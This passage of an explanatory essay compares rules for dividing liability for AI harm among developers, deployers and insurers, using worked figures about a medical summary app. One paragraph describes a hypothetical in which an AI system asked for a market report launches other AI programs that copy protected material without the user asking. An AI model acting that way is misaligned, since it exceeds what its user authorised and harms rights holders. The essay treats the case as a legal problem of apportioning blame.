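| Each is liable only if careless | $400,000 | Yes | $2 million if the deployer was careless, otherwise nothing |
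| Deployer alone is liable and must hold $20 million of insurance | Up to $200,000, from the deployer | Yes, if the insurer rewards testing | $20 million |

The example favours rules that extend liability to the developer because the developer can take the useful precaution. If the useful precaution were a nurse checking each summary at the clinic, a rule that made only the developer liable would do much worse.

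### Deployer first

In The Regulatory Review, Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when people used their tools to break securities law. He argues that liability should fall on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent a violation most cheaply, and that this is the user of the model. A stockbroking firm already has a compliance team, and even an individual investor can buy legal advice about one known activity for less than a developer would spend guarding against every possible violation.

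Solowey accepts that holding one obvious company liable would make cases cheaper to litigate, but thinks the worse incentives would outweigh the savings. The article quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's warning that full liability for every kind of output would probably bankrupt AI providers.

This argument is convincing for misuse by a competent, solvent business. It is harder to apply to a hidden weakness in the model, where the developer may be able to prevent harm at the lowest cost. The warning about bankruptcy is also weaker against the bill than against unlimited strict liability, because the bill exempted providers that took reasonable preventive steps. Solowey replies that Gary Gensler, who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, had interpreted the bill as proposing strict liability.

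### Developer first

A developer can fix a weakness once for every product built on its model, and the leading developers can pay large awards. The proposed AI LEAD Act would go some way toward holding developers liable. According to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state legislation. The bill would also let states keep stronger protections.

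The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* summarises a broader argument for holding businesses strictly liable. If AI decisions are too opaque for victims to prove carelessness or a defect, strict liability would still give companies a reason to be careful, and their insurance would compensate the injured. It also summarises an article objecting that this theory ignores how far wider liability would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. One likely reason for the higher cost is that liability insurance pays for lawyers and disputes before any money reaches a patient, while the patient's own health insurance mostly doesn't.

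The more direct objection is that a deployer that owes nothing has little reason to pay for a nurse to check the summaries. The developer can make such checks a condition of access, but it can't easily verify them across thousands of customers. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, too, a floor on the upstream company alone can achieve less safety than floors on both companies.

### Joint and several liability with recourse

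Joint and several liability gives the developer the strongest reason to act when the deployer cannot pay its full share, which is also when contracts fail. If the deployer could pay its 70%, testing would save the developer only $60,000, but it would save the deployer $140,000, and the deployer could pay for the tests. If the deployer can pay only $2 million, the developer bears the other $18 million, so it has its own reason to test and to ask about a customer's finances before selling to it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive uses joint and several liability.

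The drawback is that a company can pay far more than its share of the loss. In the example, the developer is 30% responsible but bears 90% of the loss, and it would bear the same 90% if the court had found it only 5% responsible. Developers might respond by refusing small customers or demanding insurance that those customers can't get. Some of those refusals would be desirable, but others would keep out careful start-ups.

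Some American states limit the problem by applying the rule only to defendants whose responsibility passes a threshold, often around 50%. With this deployer, raising a developer's share of responsibility from 49% to 51% would increase what it pays from $9.8 million to $18 million, so both sides would spend heavily on arguing over those two percentage points.

The rule also gives a company a reason to monitor the others without giving it the means to do so, as the bank Evolve found with Synapse. It is better suited to a developer that hosts its model, and can see how customers use it, than to one that has published its weights.

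### Shares set by control or by change in capability

A court could instead divide the loss according to what each company did to the model. Zhang proposes this for fine-tuners, who would owe a duty of care throughout fine-tuning and be separately liable for their data. They would also be liable for new capabilities that were objectively foreseeable, and would have to disclose risks and keep records. Zhang sees the EU's rule on substantial modification as a step in this direction, and says that China's rules on generative AI have no specific way to attribute responsibility to fine-tuners.

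Mukherjee and Chang propose a way for courts to trace responsibility when an AI system acts with little supervision. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system launches other AI programs that copy protected material on a large scale. The programs can't be sued, and the user never asked for the copying. The court would draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved and the causal links between them. It would examine the goals each system pursued, what the system could predict and its safeguards, as substitutes for intent, foresight and care. It would then use the graph to apportion blame among the developer, fine-tuner, deployer and user.

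*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the data that goes into a system. It proposes allocating liability between developers and deployers based on how often the system is deployed and whether the harm arose because the world has changed since training or because someone manipulated the data.

These approaches consider what each company did, regardless of what it earned, but they are less good at setting each company's share of the loss. Suppose a patient is hurt because the model left an allergy out of a summary and the app's maker had removed the doctor's review of it. If either failure had been avoided, the patient would not have been hurt, so each company caused all of the harm. A causal graph can show both links, but a court can't use it by itself to decide whether to split the loss 50–50 or 80–20.

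Juries assign such percentages in ordinary accident cases, so this objection isn't fatal. But dividing liability this way makes the outcome hard to predict, and a predictable share would have the same weakness as any fixed share unless careful companies owed nothing. It also doesn't help when a deployer can't pay its portion. Zhang's record-keeping duty may be the most useful part of these proposals, because every rule that depends on conduct needs evidence of that conduct.

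### Negligence backed by prior regulation

Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence, partly because a developer doesn't capture all the benefits of its model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model brings society $300 million of benefits a year, of which the developer earns $50 million, and causes $80 million of harm however careful the developer is. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $30 million a year and might withdraw the model, although society is $220 million better off with it. Under negligence, a careful developer could keep offering it. The argument would be much weaker for a model with few wider benefits.

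Negligence also covers cases that product liability may not, such as harm from a model that a company uses only internally. Ramakrishnan would extend it to some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. The proposed malfunction rule would help with proof when a model did something close to a crime, or plainly failed to perform as safely as people were entitled to expect.

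A fault standard also slightly reduces the judgment-proof problem, which is another of Ramakrishnan's reasons for preferring it. Under strict liability, a deployer with $2 million would spend at most $20,000 on a precaution that cut the same 2% risk to 1%. Under a fault standard, it would spend up to $40,000 if the precaution also freed it from liability.

The drawback is that a court must decide, years later, what careful development required, using evidence that the developer mostly controls. People harmed despite a company's care would also have to bear their own losses or rely on their own insurance. To address the evidence problem, Ramakrishnan proposes outside checks on developers before release. The article calls existing regulation of this kind "anemic", so for now the proposal lacks one of its two parts.

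### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could leave the deployer liable and require it to carry insurance. Before the insurer's costs and profit, $20 million of coverage would cost $400,000 a year without the developer's testing and $200,000 with it. The deployer could offer the developer up to the $200,000 a year it would save to do the tests, as a solvent company would. Victims could collect the whole award, and nobody would have to decide whether the developer had really been in charge.

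This works only if the insurer knows whether the testing happened. If it charged $400,000 either way, the deployer would gain nothing from the tests. A company with $2 million might also be unable to afford the premium. That could be the right result if the product's expected harm exceeds its earnings, but a poor one if insurers overcharged because they had little data.

Insurers also need claims to be reasonably independent of each other. An insurer with 1,000 of these policies would expect about 20 claims a year, or $400 million, if each app failed separately. If all the apps used the same model and one faulty update caused every app to harm people, the insurer would owe $20 billion. Insurers could cap what they pay for any one model or refuse to cover AI, and the optional exclusions that Verisk drafted show that at least some insurers want to refuse. A compulsory scheme would probably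 need a public backstop for very large losses, so taxpayers would carry some of the risk.

### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute, whose Restatements judges consult on ordinary accidents, has also taken up the question. In October 2024 its council approved a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which aims to set out principles, based on existing tort law, for assigning responsibility for harm that AI systems cause. Its reporters, or lead drafters, are Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ramakrishnan. The participants include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as judges, professors and trial lawyers.

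The institute chose to write principles because there are too few decided cases to restate. In Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld described the aim as working out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". The podcast covered how liability might be divided among developers, deployers, integrators (companies that build models into other products) and users. According to The ALI Adviser, Geistfeld named responsibility along the supply chain as one of the hard questions when the project began, along with open-source models and AI systems' growing autonomy.

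The project covers only bodily injury and property damage. It could help with the missed allergy, but not with Derek Mobley's complaint about hiring software or a claim by someone who lost money because a chatbot misinformed them. The institute left copyright, defamation and privacy to its other projects.

The American Law Institute's AI project is not close to a final text. The institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026) listed the project as ongoing and reported that members voted on drafts from seven other projects at the May 2026 annual meeting. The institute scheduled a meeting on a draft for 26 June, and only members and participants can read the drafts. The law firm Ballard Spahr expects courts and policymakers to face these questions long before the final volume appears.

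Ramakrishnan defends negligence in the article, which may indicate where the project is heading. But the institute's members and council have to approve the text and can send a section back for revision, as they did in May with one from the corporate governance project. Courts will be free to ignore the finished principles, just as they are free to ignore the Restatements.

### The facts that divide the proposals

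Several of these disagreements are about measurable facts, such as who can detect a fault. Suppose the medical app drops an allergy from one summary in 2,000, and a clinic checks 200 summaries a month against the recordings. The clinic has only about a 10% chance of seeing an omission in a given month. If 1,000 clinics did the same and pooled their results, they would find about 100 omissions a month. Kretschmer and colleagues similarly think human oversight is useful mainly for faults that recur systematically.

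A developer that hosts the model receives the recordings and summaries from all these clinics, so it could look for omissions if it had permission to read them and knew that allergies mattered. The case for making developers liable is strong if they can find such faults at reasonable cost. If only a clinician can recognise the faults, there is a better case for starting with the deployer, provided that someone collects the clinics' findings. A developer that publishes the weights instead could find the fault only by testing before release.

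Another dispute is over how often deployers fail to pay. Suppose ten deployers each face a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $20 million harm, and the same $100,000 of testing would halve that chance for all of them. A deployer that could pay in full would gain $20,000, and one with only $2 million to lose would gain $2,000. If five of the ten had only $2 million, the group would gain $110,000 and could in principle buy the testing. If six did, it would gain only $92,000 and could not. A few deployers that cannot pay in full might therefore weaken incentives only slightly, although their victims would still not be fully compensated.

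There seems to be no reliable count of deployers that have failed to pay injury awards. Too few AI injury cases have ended in an award for court records to show a rate, and settlements are often confidential. Insurers know which deployers they cover and for how much, and developers could ask customers for the same information when they sign up. Without it, lawmakers choosing between deployer-first liability and joint and several liability are largely guessing how many deployers have the resources of an airline and how many have only $2 million.
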